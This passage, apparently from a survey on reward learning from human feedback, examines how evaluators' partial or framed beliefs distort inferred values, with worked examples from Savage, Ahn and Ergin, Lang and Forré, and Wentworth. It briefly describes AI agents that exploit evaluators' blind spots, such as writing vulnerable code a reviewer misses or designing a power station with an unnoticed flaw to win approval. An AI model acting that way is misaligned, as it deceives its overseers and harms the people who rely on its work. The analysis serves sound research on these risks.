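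Random noise is a less convincing explanation of the fault tree results. Suppose people produce noisy estimates like these and then rescale them to add up to 100. The answer for mischief on the full diagram was only 5.1, which limits d to about 0.07. That much noise would lower the answer for "all other problems" on the first short diagram from 47 to about 37, but people answered 14.

Which theory is right matters because an observer who assumes the evaluator has one fixed belief can mistake a change of description for a change of values. Suppose a working program is worth 10 to an evaluator and a broken one is worth nothing. If a report mentions "possible faults", the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the program is broken, and expects a value of 8. If the report lists the faults one by one, the evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance, and expects 6. An observer who assumed 20%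 in both cases would conclude that the value of a working program had fallen from 10 to 7.5.

### Small worlds

Decision theorists have long known that people simplify. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) shows how to derive a person's probabilities and values from choices that follow certain rules. Savage accepted that nobody could consider everything that might happen, and expected people to follow the rules within a *small world*. Each state of a small world combines many states of the full *grand world*.

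Savage also saw that choices in a small world could follow every rule and still imply the wrong probabilities. Suppose someone can win a picnic hamper by betting on whether their train will be late, and they think late and on time are equally likely. Suppose also that it rains exactly when the train is late, and that a hamper is worth only 1 to them on a wet day and 3 on a dry one. The bet on "late" is then worth 1/2 × 1 and the bet on "on time" is worth 1/2 × 3. An observer who describes the outcomes only as "hamper" and "no hamper" would infer that the person thinks the train has a 25% chance of being late.

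This is state-dependent utility again, but here the coarse description causes it. If the observer had listed "hamper in the rain" and "hamper in the sun" as separate outcomes, each would have had a fixed value.

Savage's person has consistent beliefs within each small world. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, describe someone whose beliefs change with the way we divide up the possibilities. A *partition* is a division of everything that could happen into cases that don't overlap, like the headings on a fault tree. In their model, the person has a weight ν for every event, and the weights of the parts don't have to add up to the weight of the whole. Given a partition into cases A₁ to Aₙ, the person's probability for case Aᵢ is

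P(Aᵢ) = ν(Aᵢ) / (ν(A₁) + … + ν(Aₙ))

The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility, using these probabilities.

We can test this model on the fault trees by using the answers to the full diagram as weights, which are 26.4 for the battery, 19.3 for the fuel system and 7.6 for the engine. If we give "all other problems" on the first short diagram a weight of 8.6, the model predicts 42.6% for the battery, 31.2% for fuel, 12.3% for the engine and 13.9% for everything else. The actual answers were 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%. We chose the 8.6 to fit these answers, but the proportions among the other three are almost exactly right. The second short diagram fits less well. With a similarly fitted weight for "all other problems", the model predicts about 39%, 29% and 10% for starting, ignition and mischief, while the actual answers were about 36%, 34% and 7%.

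These weights are far from ordinary probabilities. In a supplement to the paper, Ahn and Ergin (2010) examine *monotone* weights, meaning that an event never has less weight than a smaller event inside it. The fault-tree weights fail even this modest condition. "All other problems" on the first short diagram includes every failure of the starting system, but its weight is 8.6, while the starting system alone has 19.5.

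### Partitions that nobody sees

The researchers chose the headings in the fault-tree experiments, whereas an evaluator who reads a log chooses their own. In *Framing and Ambiguity*, Safonov (2023) asks what happens to this kind of theory if an observer can't see how the person has framed a decision.

The framing may even change from one comparison to the next. *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models* (Kopylov, 2015) considers people whose beliefs depend on which two options they are comparing. Suppose an evaluator usually thinks program X is worth 5, program Z 4.5 and program Y 4. When they compare X with Y, a difference between the two programs' logs reminds them of hidden errors, and X seems worth only 3. They will tend to prefer X to Z, Z to Y, and Y to X.

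No return function can produce this cycle if the evaluator has one fixed belief about each program. The cycle is a problem for the method of comparing everything with a single reference trajectory, but an observer who compared all three pairs of programs would notice that something was wrong. The evaluator who consistently mistook a hovering hand for a grasp gave consistent answers, so checking them for cycles would not reveal the mistake.

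An evaluator may also never have thought of hidden errors. The economist Schipper proposes a way to distinguish this from being sure that there are none. An event is *null* if what a person would get in it makes no difference to their choices. Someone who is sure that there are no hidden errors treats "there is a hidden error" as null, but not "there is no hidden error". Someone who has never thought of hidden errors treats both as null. But Schipper also shows that a model without unawareness, in which the person gives some sets of states zero probability, would lead to exactly the same choices. An observer can therefore detect that the person isn't considering something, but can't tell from choices alone which model describes this correctly.

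### Beliefs about an agent's ability

Most of the evidence so far comes from people estimating probabilities or planning their own actions. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied people acting as evaluators. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that taught the simulated robot to do a backflip.

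They suggest that people who compare two clips also consider what the machine would do next, and how well it would copy what they approve of. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short route along a cliff and another shows it taking a longer route inland. The short route is better for a skilled driver and much worse for a clumsy one. An evaluator's choice therefore depends on how good a driver they think the car is, even if they see both clips perfectly.

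To test this, the researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated car obeying the law and overtaking safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips showed legal driving on the same road for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. For example, it might overtake a slow vehicle in one clip and wait behind it in the other.

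The final analysis included 46 people in each group and compared each person's average answer, counting only answers they gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers call the difference small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we took one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

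Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups should have had similar values on average, so the difference between them probably came from what they believed about the car. An observer who ignored those beliefs would conclude that people who had watched a crash video cared more about safety. GPT-4 also rated the crash group's comments about the car's driving skills as less favourable, so the video seems to have changed their opinion of this car and not just reminded them that roads are dangerous.

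The researchers excluded 113 of the 259 participants in quality checks. These checks and the confidence filter came after the videos, so the videos could have influenced whose answers remained. The experiment shows that a general belief such as "this car drives badly" can change people's choices, but it doesn't rule out a more detailed belief behind it.

In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues examined how much such beliefs affect the trained agent's performance. An agent crossed a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, and made some of its moves at random. A simulated evaluator compared its trajectories while assuming a particular rate of random moves, which could be wrong. When the agent made no random moves, training on comparisons from an evaluator who knew this gave an average return of 7.92, compared with between 1.71 and 3.49 for evaluators who expected random moves.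 At a rate of 50%, the average return was −7.36 with an evaluator who knew the rate and −8.45 with one who expected no random moves. At a rate of 10%, however, the evaluator who expected no random moves did better than the one who knew the true rate, with 3.11 compared with 1.47.

### Abstractions depend on goals

In the theory of construals, people choose what to consider based on what they want. This makes it harder to learn a person's beliefs first and then use them to infer their values.

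Suppose a car is in the passing lane in one of every 50 overtakes, and keeping track of the lane takes a driver 1 unit of effort. A driver who would give up 100 units to avoid a near miss gains 100/50 = 2 units on average by tracking the lane, so it is worth the effort. A driver who would give up only 40 units gains 0.8, so they leave the lane out of their construal, as does a driver who doesn't mind near misses at all.

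The second and third drivers will behave identically. An observer who assumes that everyone knows what is in the passing lane will conclude that neither driver minds near misses, but one who understands the trade-off can conclude only that both value avoiding a near miss at less than 50. Even this requires knowing how much effort it takes to keep track of the lane, because a driver who found it twice as hard would ignore the lane at any value below 100.

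Lang and colleagues' theorem about what choices reveal has the same problem. It relies on a single belief matrix B that does not depend on the return function. If people choose their abstractions to suit their values, each return function G has its own matrix B(G), and the observer has to compare B(G₁)·G₁ with B(G₂)·G₂. The driver who would give up 40 units and the driver who would give up nothing share a matrix, but the driver who would give up 100 has a different one.

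An observer can still try to infer both together, as Evans and colleagues did with the diners, by finding the construal that would best suit each possible return function. This takes more work than solving for G with a known B. It also assumes that people choose their construals well, but a driver, for example, may ignore the passing lane only because nobody taught them to check it.

What people notice can also be evidence of what they value. If a driver remembers what was in the passing lane, that is some evidence that they care about near misses, even if they never had to choose between safety and speed. Measuring awareness and recall, as Ho and colleagues did in their maze experiments, could therefore reveal something about values that choices don't. But a driver might also remember a car because it was bright red. Ho and colleagues could work out which obstacles were worth noticing because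 they already knew what people were trying to reach. An observer trying to infer what someone wants has to judge what was worth noticing without knowing the goal.

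## Can values be recovered from beliefs about outcomes or features?

Suppose a reviewer cares only about whether a program works. They think one program has a 90% chance of working and another a 40% chance, and they rate the first 8 and the second 3. If each rating is the program's expected value, then

0.9x + 0.1y = 8

0.4x + 0.6y = 3

where x is the value of a working program and y the value of a broken one. The only solution is x = 9 and y = −1. To find it, the observer needs one probability for each program, and never has to ask how the reviewer would divide that probability among trajectories.

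The calculation works because the reviewer has different beliefs about the two programs. If the reviewer gave both a 90% chance of working and rated both 8, the ratings would fit values of 9 for a working program and −1 for a failing one, but also 8 and 8, or 7 and 17. The observer couldn't even tell whether the reviewer prefers programs that work, and more ratings of programs with a 90% chance wouldn't help.

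Beliefs that are nearly the same cause a milder version of this problem. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.5(x − y) = 5, so a working program is worth 10 more than a broken one. If a careless rating adds 0.1 to the difference between the two ratings, this estimate changes by 0.2. With beliefs of 90% and 88%, the same error would change it by 5. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* describes a similar difficulty when the uncertain beliefs are the learner's own. If the trajectories that people compare barely differ in some respect, the learner needs a mathematical correction to keep its estimate stable, and this correction biases the estimate.

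Most reviewers also care whether code is safe, simple and free of syntax errors. Four yes-or-no properties give 16 possible outcomes and ten give 1,024, so a list of outcomes grows as fast as the list of states did. Lang and Forré avoid this by modeling the person as having one belief for each property.

### Features and their weights

In their model, a person has a finite list of features. The ontology λ gives the true strength of each feature in every trajectory, and the feature belief ε gives the strength the person believes each feature has after an observation. A strength can be a probability, a degree or a count, such as three syntax errors. The person also has a weight w for each feature, which is positive if they like it and negative if they don't. The return of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its features:

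G(ξ) = w₁λ₁(ξ) + w₂λ₂(ξ) + …

The person rates an observation in the same way, but using the strengths they believe in:

rating(o) = w₁ε₁(o) + w₂ε₂(o) + …

The two formulas share the same weights, so a learner can infer the weights from the ratings and then use them to calculate returns. The learner knows the features, λ and ε, and may also know a space V of weights the person could have. Lang and Forré first assume that the person can state each rating as a number, and deal with choices separately.

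The example with two outcomes fits this model, with "works" and "broken" as the features. A model with the single feature "goodness" fits too, if its true strength is G and its believed strength is the rating. Such a model fits everyone perfectly but is useless, because we would have to know G to write it down. Lang and Forré therefore look for features that are easier to specify than the return function. The theorems hold for any model that fits, so they don't show whether a useful list of features exists.

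### A vulnerability that the reviewer missed

One of Lang and Forré's examples is about code review. Four features matter to the reviewer: whether the code has a security vulnerability, whether it has syntax errors, how simple it is, and whether it is valid. Lang and Forré specify what the reviewer believes about five programs but not the weights. Suppose the weights are −5 for a vulnerability, −1 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 2 for validity. The beliefs and the resulting ratings are then as follows:

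| Program | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The strengths are only illustrative, since code with syntax errors wouldn't normally count as valid. The reviewer is right about the first four programs but missed a vulnerability in Program 5.

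Suppose a learner sees the ratings of Programs 2 to 5 and assumes that the reviewer noticed everything. The learner infers weights of −1 for syntax errors and 2 for validity from Programs 2 and 4, and then a weight of 1 for simplicity from Program 3. The learner sees that Program 5 is valid, has a vulnerability and is rated 2. Validity already accounts for that rating, so the learner concludes that a vulnerability has a weight of 0.

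This could badly mislead an agent trained on the result. A simple, valid program with a vulnerability would get 3 points, while a safe, valid program that isn't simple would get 2. Under the reviewer's actual values, the vulnerable program is worth −2. If vulnerable code is easier to keep simple, the agent will learn to write it.

A learner that knows what the reviewer believed treats the rating of Program 5 as a rating of a safe program. This avoids a false conclusion about how the reviewer values vulnerabilities, but it leaves the learner with no evidence of the true weight, because the reviewer didn't notice a vulnerability in any of the four programs. Weights of −5, 0 and 5 all fit the ratings.

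The learner can infer the value of a vulnerability from the rating of Program 1. The reviewer noticed the vulnerability in that program and rated it −3. Since validity contributes 2, the vulnerability must contribute −5. If the ratings are exact, one noticed vulnerability is enough for this inference. The learner can then also subtract 5 from the return of Program 5, even though the reviewer still misjudges that program.

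The rating of Program 1 helps the other learner much less. Programs 1 and 5 now seem to have the same features but ratings of −3 and 2, which is impossible in its model. If it minimizes squared error, it will estimate a weight of −2.5 for a vulnerability. If the reviewer misses nine vulnerabilities for every one they notice, the estimate shrinks to −0.5. More ratings of the same kind won't change this, because the learner is averaging over two different beliefs.

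The learner can use the weight of −5 only if it can find the vulnerabilities that the reviewer misses, which is why Lang and Forré assume that it knows λ. Similarly, a learner that knew how much the robot hand's evaluators valued a grasp would still have to recognise a real grasp to reward it.

### Which mistakes the ratings can't rule out

We can put the believed strengths in a table E, with a row for each observation, and the true strengths in a table Λ, with a row for each trajectory. If w is the list of weights, the ratings are E·w and the returns are Λ·w. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity is

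Λ(ker E ∩ V)

The kernel of E contains every change to the weights that leaves all the ratings unchanged. Intersecting it with V keeps only the changes that prior knowledge allows. Applying Λ turns each remaining change into a change to the returns.

To prove this, suppose w is the true list of weights and w′ is another allowed list that fits the same ratings. Then E·w′ = E·w, so w′ − w is in ker E. It is also in V, because V is a linear space that contains both lists. The error in the returns, Λ·(w′ − w), is therefore in the ambiguity. Conversely, adding any member of ker E ∩ V to w gives another allowed list that fits the ratings.

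With only Programs 2 to 5, adding 1 to the weight of a vulnerability changes no rating but raises the return of every program that contains a vulnerability. If Program 1 is included, ker E contains only zero, so the ambiguity disappears.

The formula doesn't contain the weights or the ratings, so before anyone rates a set of programs, a learner could work out which mistakes the set would fail to rule out and look for other programs to show the reviewer. To do this, it would need to predict what the reviewer will notice in each program.

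Some uncertainty about the weights is harmless because it doesn't affect any return. For example, a feature's weight doesn't matter if the feature has a strength of zero in every possible trajectory. If two features always have equal strengths, only the sum of their weights matters. Λ removes such differences in weights, so they don't count as ambiguity even if the ratings can't resolve them.

### Complete models

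A belief model is complete if its ambiguity is zero. Lang and Forré prove (Theorem 2.11) that this holds if the true strengths in every possible trajectory can be written as a linear combination of strengths that the person believed in after some observation.

Take a new program that is simple and valid but has a vulnerability, so that its true strengths are (1, 0, 1, 1). We can get these by adding the beliefs about Programs 1 and 3 and subtracting the beliefs about Program 5:

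(1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 0, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 1)

Returns and ratings use the same weights, so the same combination of ratings gives the return, −3 + 3 − 2 = −2. The learner doesn't need to calculate the weights, and the reviewer doesn't need to see this program, or to judge it correctly if they do.

This condition is much weaker than requiring the reviewer to be right about everything. If V allows all weights, any feature that can occur must sometimes seem present to the person. The person's beliefs about the features must also vary separately. Suppose a reviewer believes that a program is simple exactly when it is valid. Then we could learn from the ratings only that simplicity and validity are worth 3 together, even if the reviewer had seen thousands of programs. This would matter once an agent could write valid programs that are not simple.

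The condition is also necessary if V allows all weights. If V is smaller, a model can be complete without meeting the condition, because prior knowledge can supply the missing information.

### Faithful models

Lang and Forré call a model *faithful* if, whenever two allowed lists of weights give each possible trajectory the same return, they also give each observation the same rating. Completeness is the converse condition that lists giving the same ratings also give the same returns. Faithfulness holds if the believed strengths after each observation are a linear combination of the true strengths in possible trajectories.

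Beliefs that come from a probability distribution over trajectories are always faithful, because the believed strengths are then averages of the true strengths, weighted by the probabilities. A faithful belief can still be wrong. For example, the belief that Program 5 is safe is faithful if a safe program of that kind is possible, even if Program 5 itself is unsafe.

The person from earlier who gives 60% to death from natural causes but a total of 80% to its three kinds has an unfaithful belief. In every real life history, the figure for natural causes equals the total for its three kinds. The same is true of any linear combination of histories, so this belief can't be one.

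Suppose this person gives "natural causes" a weight of 1 and each of its three kinds a weight of 0. Giving each kind a weight of 1 and "natural causes" a weight of 0 would produce the same returns for every real history. But the first set of weights gives a rating of 0.6 and the second gives a rating of 0.8.

Recovering returns doesn't require faithfulness. The learner has to know each of this person's inconsistent beliefs, but it can then put them into E like any others. No row of the belief matrix B fits them, so this is an advantage of beliefs about features.

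### Filling gaps with prior knowledge

Lang and Forré give a simple example of how V can make up for missing feedback. A child rates stories by their rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The child gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral lesson, and 1 to a story with non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson, where each feature has a strength of 1. A third story, with strengths of 3 for non-linear storytelling and 2 for moral lessons, gets 4.

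The last two ratings imply weights of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons, and the rating of the first story then implies a weight of −2 for rule-breaking. None of the stories is scary, so the weight of scariness could be anything. But if the learner knows that children's weights for scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites, it can infer that scariness has a weight of 1.

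A more realistic kind of prior knowledge is that some differences don't matter to the person. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand on a two-by-two grid starts in the square diagonally opposite a button. At each of three steps, it can press or try to move left, right, up or down. Pressing is worth 1 point if the hand is on the button and nothing otherwise.

An evaluator looks at the grid from below, so they can see which columns the hand and the button are in, but not which rows. They can see when the hand presses, but they can't see attempts to move unless the hand changes column. After each observation, they treat all trajectories that would have looked the same as equally likely.

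The learner knows that only pressing can matter to the evaluator, and that rotating or reflecting the grid makes no difference to them. This leaves three unknown weights, for pressing when the hand is diagonal to the button, next to it, or on it. Three observations are enough to find them:

- The hand presses three times without moving. It must be diagonal to the button each time. The evaluator gives a rating of 0, so the weight for pressing there is 0.
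- The hand stays in its own column, does something other than press, and then presses twice. It could have bumped into either of two walls or moved next to the button, so there is a 1/3 chance that it is next to the button. The rating is again 0, so the weight for pressing there is also 0.
- The hand moves into the button's column, does something else that the evaluator can't see, and then presses. There is a 2/3 chance that it is next to the button and a 1/3 chance that it is on it. The rating is 1/3, so the weight for pressing on the button is 1.

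Nothing the evaluator sees makes them more than 1/3 sure that the hand has pressed the button, but the learner still recovers exactly how much the evaluator values the press.

Now suppose the learner allows a separate weight for pressing in each of the grid's 16 states, instead of assuming that reflections are irrelevant. Every trajectory has an upside-down version that looks the same from below, so the learner could give 2 points for pressing a button in the top row and 0 for pressing one in the bottom row, and still predict the same ratings. An agent trained on this return function would have no reason to press a button in the bottom row.

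The learner can't use these ratings to test its assumption that the evaluator doesn't care which way up the grid is. An evaluator who cared only about buttons in the top row could give the same ratings, and the learner would wrongly conclude that they valued buttons in the top and bottom rows equally. The same problem arises whenever prior knowledge removes an ambiguity, because the alternatives it excludes fit the feedback just as well. The learner needs some other reason to accept the assumption.

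V also can't capture some of the things we know best. Because it is a linear space, it can require two weights to be equal or opposite, or a weight to be zero. It can't require a weight to be negative, since multiplying an allowed list of weights by −1 must give another allowed list. Few people would doubt that a code reviewer dislikes vulnerabilities, but the learner can't use this to narrow V. Lang and Forré suggest that future work could use knowledge of what human values are like to choose between the remaining return functions.

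### When choices reveal less than ratings

Choices reveal only the differences between ratings. In the example with two outcomes, a reviewer's choices would show that the first program is worth 5 more than the second, so 0.5(x − y) = 5, and a working program must be worth 10 more than a broken one. The values could be 9 and −1 or 109 and 99, but this doesn't affect which program to write.

This is because the probabilities of "works" and "broken" always add up to 1, so adding 100 to both values adds 100 to every expected value and to every actual return. Lang and Forré prove a general version for models they call *balanced*. The strengths must have the same non-zero total after every observation and the same non-zero total for every trajectory, although the two totals can differ. V must also allow us to add the same number to every weight. Choices then leave the same ambiguity as ratings,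 apart from a constant added to every return. Additive returns meet the condition if all trajectories have the same length, because the strengths then count a fixed number of steps.

The features of code don't have a constant total. Suppose the reviewer compares only Programs 1, 2, 3 and 5, and believes that all four are valid. Compared with Program 5, the others are worth −5, −1 and 1, which are the weights of a vulnerability, a syntax error and simplicity. Validity adds the same amount to all four programs, so it cancels out of every comparison. Its weight therefore can't be inferred from the choices, although it could have been inferred from the rating of 2 for Program 5.

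A learner might then give validity a weight of 0. It would give 1 point to a program that is simple but invalid, and 0 to one that is valid but not simple. The reviewer values these programs at 1 and 2, so the learner ranks them in the wrong order. The unknown constant did not affect comparisons among the four programs, but it matters for programs of a kind that the reviewer never compared.

Adding Program 4 fixes this, because its validity has a different strength. Program 4 is worth 1 less than Program 5, and three syntax errors account for −3, so the extra unit of validity must be worth 2. Changing totals can therefore be harmless if the observations are varied enough.

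Part of the advantage of ratings also depends on the model's assumption that a program with none of the four features has a value of exactly 0. Ratings reveal the weight of validity only because of this assumption. If we add "invalid" as a fifth feature with its own weight, ratings of valid programs no longer reveal how much better a valid program is than an invalid one.

### A list that leaves something out

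So far, the learner has known exactly which features matter. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has a list of these features for a real person, and a learner with the wrong list can reach confident but mistaken conclusions.

Suppose the reviewer also likes clear comments, with a weight of 3, and only Program 3 has them. Its rating is then 6 instead of 3. A learner that doesn't include comments as a feature will give simplicity a weight of 4 instead of 1. An agent trained on these weights would make its programs too simple and might leave out the comments.

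Five ratings with four unknown weights allow one check. The beliefs about Program 4 equal three times those about Program 2 minus those about Program 5, so the ratings must satisfy the same equation, and they do: 3 × 1 − 2 = 1. The check doesn't reveal the missing feature because that feature affects only Program 3. The learner could find the mistake by asking for a rating of a simple program without comments, but it would need a reason to try that program.

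A longer list of features is safer but requires more feedback. Without prior knowledge, each added feature that can vary independently requires at least one more rating, and that rating must come from an observation in which the person's beliefs also vary independently. The formalism also assumes that ε doesn't depend on the weights, but people may look only for the features that matter to them.

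### Weights that don't simply add up

A weighted sum penalizes a vulnerability by the same amount in every program. But a vulnerability may do no harm in a program that doesn't run, and an extra unit of simplicity may be worth less in a program that is already simple. A separate feature for "vulnerable and valid" could handle the first case but would lengthen the feature list. Lang and Forré leave return functions that aren't weighted sums to future work.

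Linearity also explains why a single number can represent an uncertain belief about a feature. Suppose one reviewer is sure that a program has exactly one vulnerability, and another thinks it has either none or two, with equal probability. Both expect one vulnerability on average, so ε is 1 for both. If the program loses 5 points for each vulnerability, both reviewers expect it to lose 5. But if it loses 5 points in total for having one or more, the second reviewer expects it to lose only 2.5. In that case, two reviewers with the same values should give different ratings, but the model would predict the same rating for both.

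Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical. They don't compare their formula with ratings from real people, so we don't know from this work how closely a weighted sum can describe those ratings.

### Features that may not exist

The ontology λ is supposed to give the true strength of every feature in every trajectory. A compiler can usually supply this for a syntax error, but it's less clear that other things people value have a true strength.

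John Wentworth raises this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay about what an AI would need to know to learn human values. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear rather than observe directly. Wentworth calls these things *latent variables* in a person's model of the world. He assumes the person is a perfect Bayesian reasoner who chooses whatever has the highest expected value according to that model, so the difficulty doesn't come from biases or limited reasoning.

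People want others to be happy, not just to seem happy, so their values depend on how things really are. But these values can't be defined directly in terms of fundamental physics, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. The *pointers problem* is to find out what in the world, or in an AI's model of it, corresponds to the variables in a person's model of the world, and what it means for them to correspond.

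Wentworth uses the happiness of ghosts as an example of a variable that may correspond to nothing. Suppose someone values the happiness of an old house's ghosts at 4 and giving people homes at 3. They believe that leaving the house empty makes the ghosts happy and that turning it into flats would give people homes, so they rate the empty house 4 and the flats 3. If there are no ghosts, the obvious choice is to give the ghosts' happiness a true strength of zero in every trajectory. The flats then have a return of 3 and the empty house a return of 0.

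The person's beliefs aren't faithful, because the weight they give to ghosts affects their ratings but not any returns. The learner can still recover all the returns. It also has a reason to keep ghosts on its list, because without them it might conclude that the person valued empty houses for their own sake.

The answer of zero also makes sense for someone whose wish is conditional. A person can want any ghosts that exist to be happy, even without believing in ghosts. An AI that knows there are no ghosts can ignore this wish without going against it.

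But zero isn't a neutral choice for everyone. On learning that there are no ghosts, the owner of the house might be glad to build the flats. Or they might realise that they wanted to honour the people who once lived there, and still prefer to leave the house alone. If someone justified nearly everything they did by its effect on their ancestors' spirits, replacing all of those effects with zero would leave them with almost no values.

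People sometimes discover that something they cared about isn't what they thought, and work out what to care about instead. An AI could try to learn how they do this and use the translation they would accept on reflection, which seems better than imposing one rule on everybody. But λ would then depend partly on the person's values, so a learner could no longer treat it as a known fact about the world and infer only the weights.

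Many variables do correspond to something in the world. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise trees, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Language models have also become much better at using everyday concepts since his essay, so an AI may well have its own variable for "tree" or "happy". But we would still need to identify that variable and train the AI to act on it. If its training rewards it for a person's approval, an AI could understand what that person means by a safe power station and still design one with a flaw they won't notice.

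Another of Wentworth's examples concerns values that choices can't reveal, even if the variables do correspond to something. People can value the happiness of strangers they will never affect. In the feature model, the strangers' happiness would have the same believed strength in every option. It would cancel out of every comparison, as validity did, so a weight of 0 and a weight of 100 would lead to the same choices.

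Lang and Forré's framework offers a partial reply, because its observations don't have to be real events. A learner could describe two imaginary worlds that differ only in how happy some distant strangers are, and ask which is better. This could reveal the missing weight if people judge imaginary worlds by the same values as real ones. The person would also have to notice the difference. In an example from Wentworth's essay, an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. They rank worlds low if pictures of mass graves appear in the news, but overlook the killings in the other worlds, so the AI wrongly infers that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

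That mistake has the same structure as the missed vulnerability, and knowing what the person noticed could correct it. Wentworth points out that calling it a mistake assumes there is a true answer. There clearly is one for mass killings, but this is less clear for things that a person's concepts were never meant to cover. Wentworth mentions premodern thinkers, whose models of the world might have had no place for genetic engineering. If one of them valued food for being natural, there may be no true answer to how natural a field of genetically modified rice is until they have thought about what they meant by "natural".

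## Can a return function be inferred without assuming that it adds up over states?

Lang and Forré's features describe whole trajectories, so a person in their model can care about how a story ends or whether someone kept a promise. A sum of rewards for single states can't always express such concerns. Additivity is still a useful assumption, and how much an observer loses by dropping it depends on what the person sees.

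If the person sees every trajectory in full, their choices determine G up to a constant whether or not it is additive. Additivity then only reduces the number of comparisons the observer needs. Suppose a contractor works carefully or sloppily, and the job then succeeds or fails. A client rates a careful success 10, a careful failure 4 and a sloppy failure 2. If the client's return is additive, success is worth 6 more than failure however the contractor worked, so a sloppy success is worth 8. The observer can predict this rating without asking, or can ask for it to test the assumption. If the client rates a sloppy success 6, the return isn't additive and the observer can drop the assumption.

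### Careful and sloppy work

Now suppose the client sees how careful jobs turn out but not how sloppy ones do. They think a sloppy job is equally likely to succeed or fail, and they rate it 5. The returns of a sloppy success and a sloppy failure must therefore average 5, so they are 5 + t and 5 − t, respectively, for some number t.

If returns are additive, success must be worth 6 more than failure after sloppy work, as it is after careful work, so t is 3 and the returns are 8 and 2. Without additivity, any value of t fits. If t is 0, the client doesn't care whether sloppy work succeeds, and if t is negative, they would rather it failed.

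Without the assumption that return adds up over states, the ambiguity grows from ker B ∩ im Γ to all of ker B. This kernel is always nonzero if each trajectory determines its observation and two trajectories produce the same one. Lang and colleagues show that if the person considers only the k trajectories that could have produced an observation, their rating of it leaves k − 1 degrees of freedom in those trajectories' returns.

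The computer with ten yes-or-no facts had 2²⁰⁰ possible trajectories and 2⁶⁰ possible logs. Without additivity, at least 2²⁰⁰ − 2⁶⁰ numbers remain undetermined, which is nearly all of them, whereas an observer who can assume additivity has at most 1,024 unknown rewards to find.

A wrong value of t does no harm if sloppy jobs really succeed half the time, because the two errors cancel. But suppose sloppy jobs succeed 90% of the time and careful ones, which often miss the deadline, succeed 50% of the time. If the client's true t is 1, careful work has an average return of 7 and sloppy work 5.8. An observer who assumes additivity estimates sloppy work's average return at 7.4 and so recommends it.

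We can restate all this with features. Take "careful", "sloppy", "success" and "failure" as the features, in that order. The client's beliefs are (1, 0, 1, 0) for a careful success, (1, 0, 0, 1) for a careful failure and (0, 1, ½, ½) for a sloppy job. The true strengths in a sloppy success are a combination of these:

(0, 1, ½, ½) + ½ · (1, 0, 1, 0) − ½ · (1, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The same holds for a sloppy failure, so the model is complete and the same combination of ratings gives the return, 5 + 5 − 2 = 8.

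We can add a fifth feature, "sloppy and successful", to allow for a client who values success differently after sloppy work. Its believed strength is ½ in a sloppy job and 0 in a careful one, but its true strength in a sloppy success is 1. Any combination of the three beliefs that gives "sloppy" a strength of 1 gives the new feature a strength of ½, so no combination matches a sloppy success, and completeness fails. Raising the new feature's weight by 2 and lowering the weight of "sloppy" by 1 leaves every rating unchanged, but it adds 1 to the return of a sloppy success and subtracts 1 from that of a sloppy failure.

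The observer can resolve this without showing the client a finished sloppy job. Suppose a cheerful message from the site raises the client's belief in success to 80%, and they rate that job 5.6. The expected return is 0.8(5 + t) + 0.2(5 − t) = 5 + 0.6t, so t is 1. Inferring the return without additivity requires some other restriction on it, and here the restriction is that the client cares about the message only as evidence of success.

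### Why feedback settles the NumPy example

Additivity plays the same role in Lang and colleagues' second installation example, where a log that shows only Python could mean either that NumPy installed without a log message or that the assistant skipped it. Suppose Python is worth 1 point, NumPy a further 5 and a failed attempt −1. If the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely, they rate this log 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5. From this rating alone, the observer learns only the average of the two returns.

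Two other logs show failures. If the assistant tries to install NumPy before Python, it fails, and the evaluator rates the log −1, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A failure therefore lowers the return by 1 point compared with an idle step. If the assistant installs Python first and then visibly fails to install NumPy, the evaluator rates the log 0. If the return is additive, this failure also lowers it by 1 point, so stopping after Python must be worth 1. The observer can then solve 0.5 × 1 + 0.5x = 3.5 and find that a quiet success is worth 6. Lang and colleagues' proof follows these steps with unknown rewards in place of the numbers.

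The proof requires a failure to cost the same before and after Python is there. An evaluator might be more annoyed when the assistant forgets that NumPy needs Python, and rate that failure −3. The observer would then infer that a failure costs 3 points, that stopping after Python is worth 3, and that a quiet success is worth only 4. If NumPy installs successfully half the time and the evaluator dislikes a verbose log by 1 point, the options after installing Python compare as follows:

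| Policy | True return | Return inferred by assuming additivity |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 3 |
| Install with the default log | 3 | 2 |
| Install with the verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The assistant would stop, although stopping is the worst of the three options. The inferred return fits all the ratings exactly, so the observer has no warning of this mistake.

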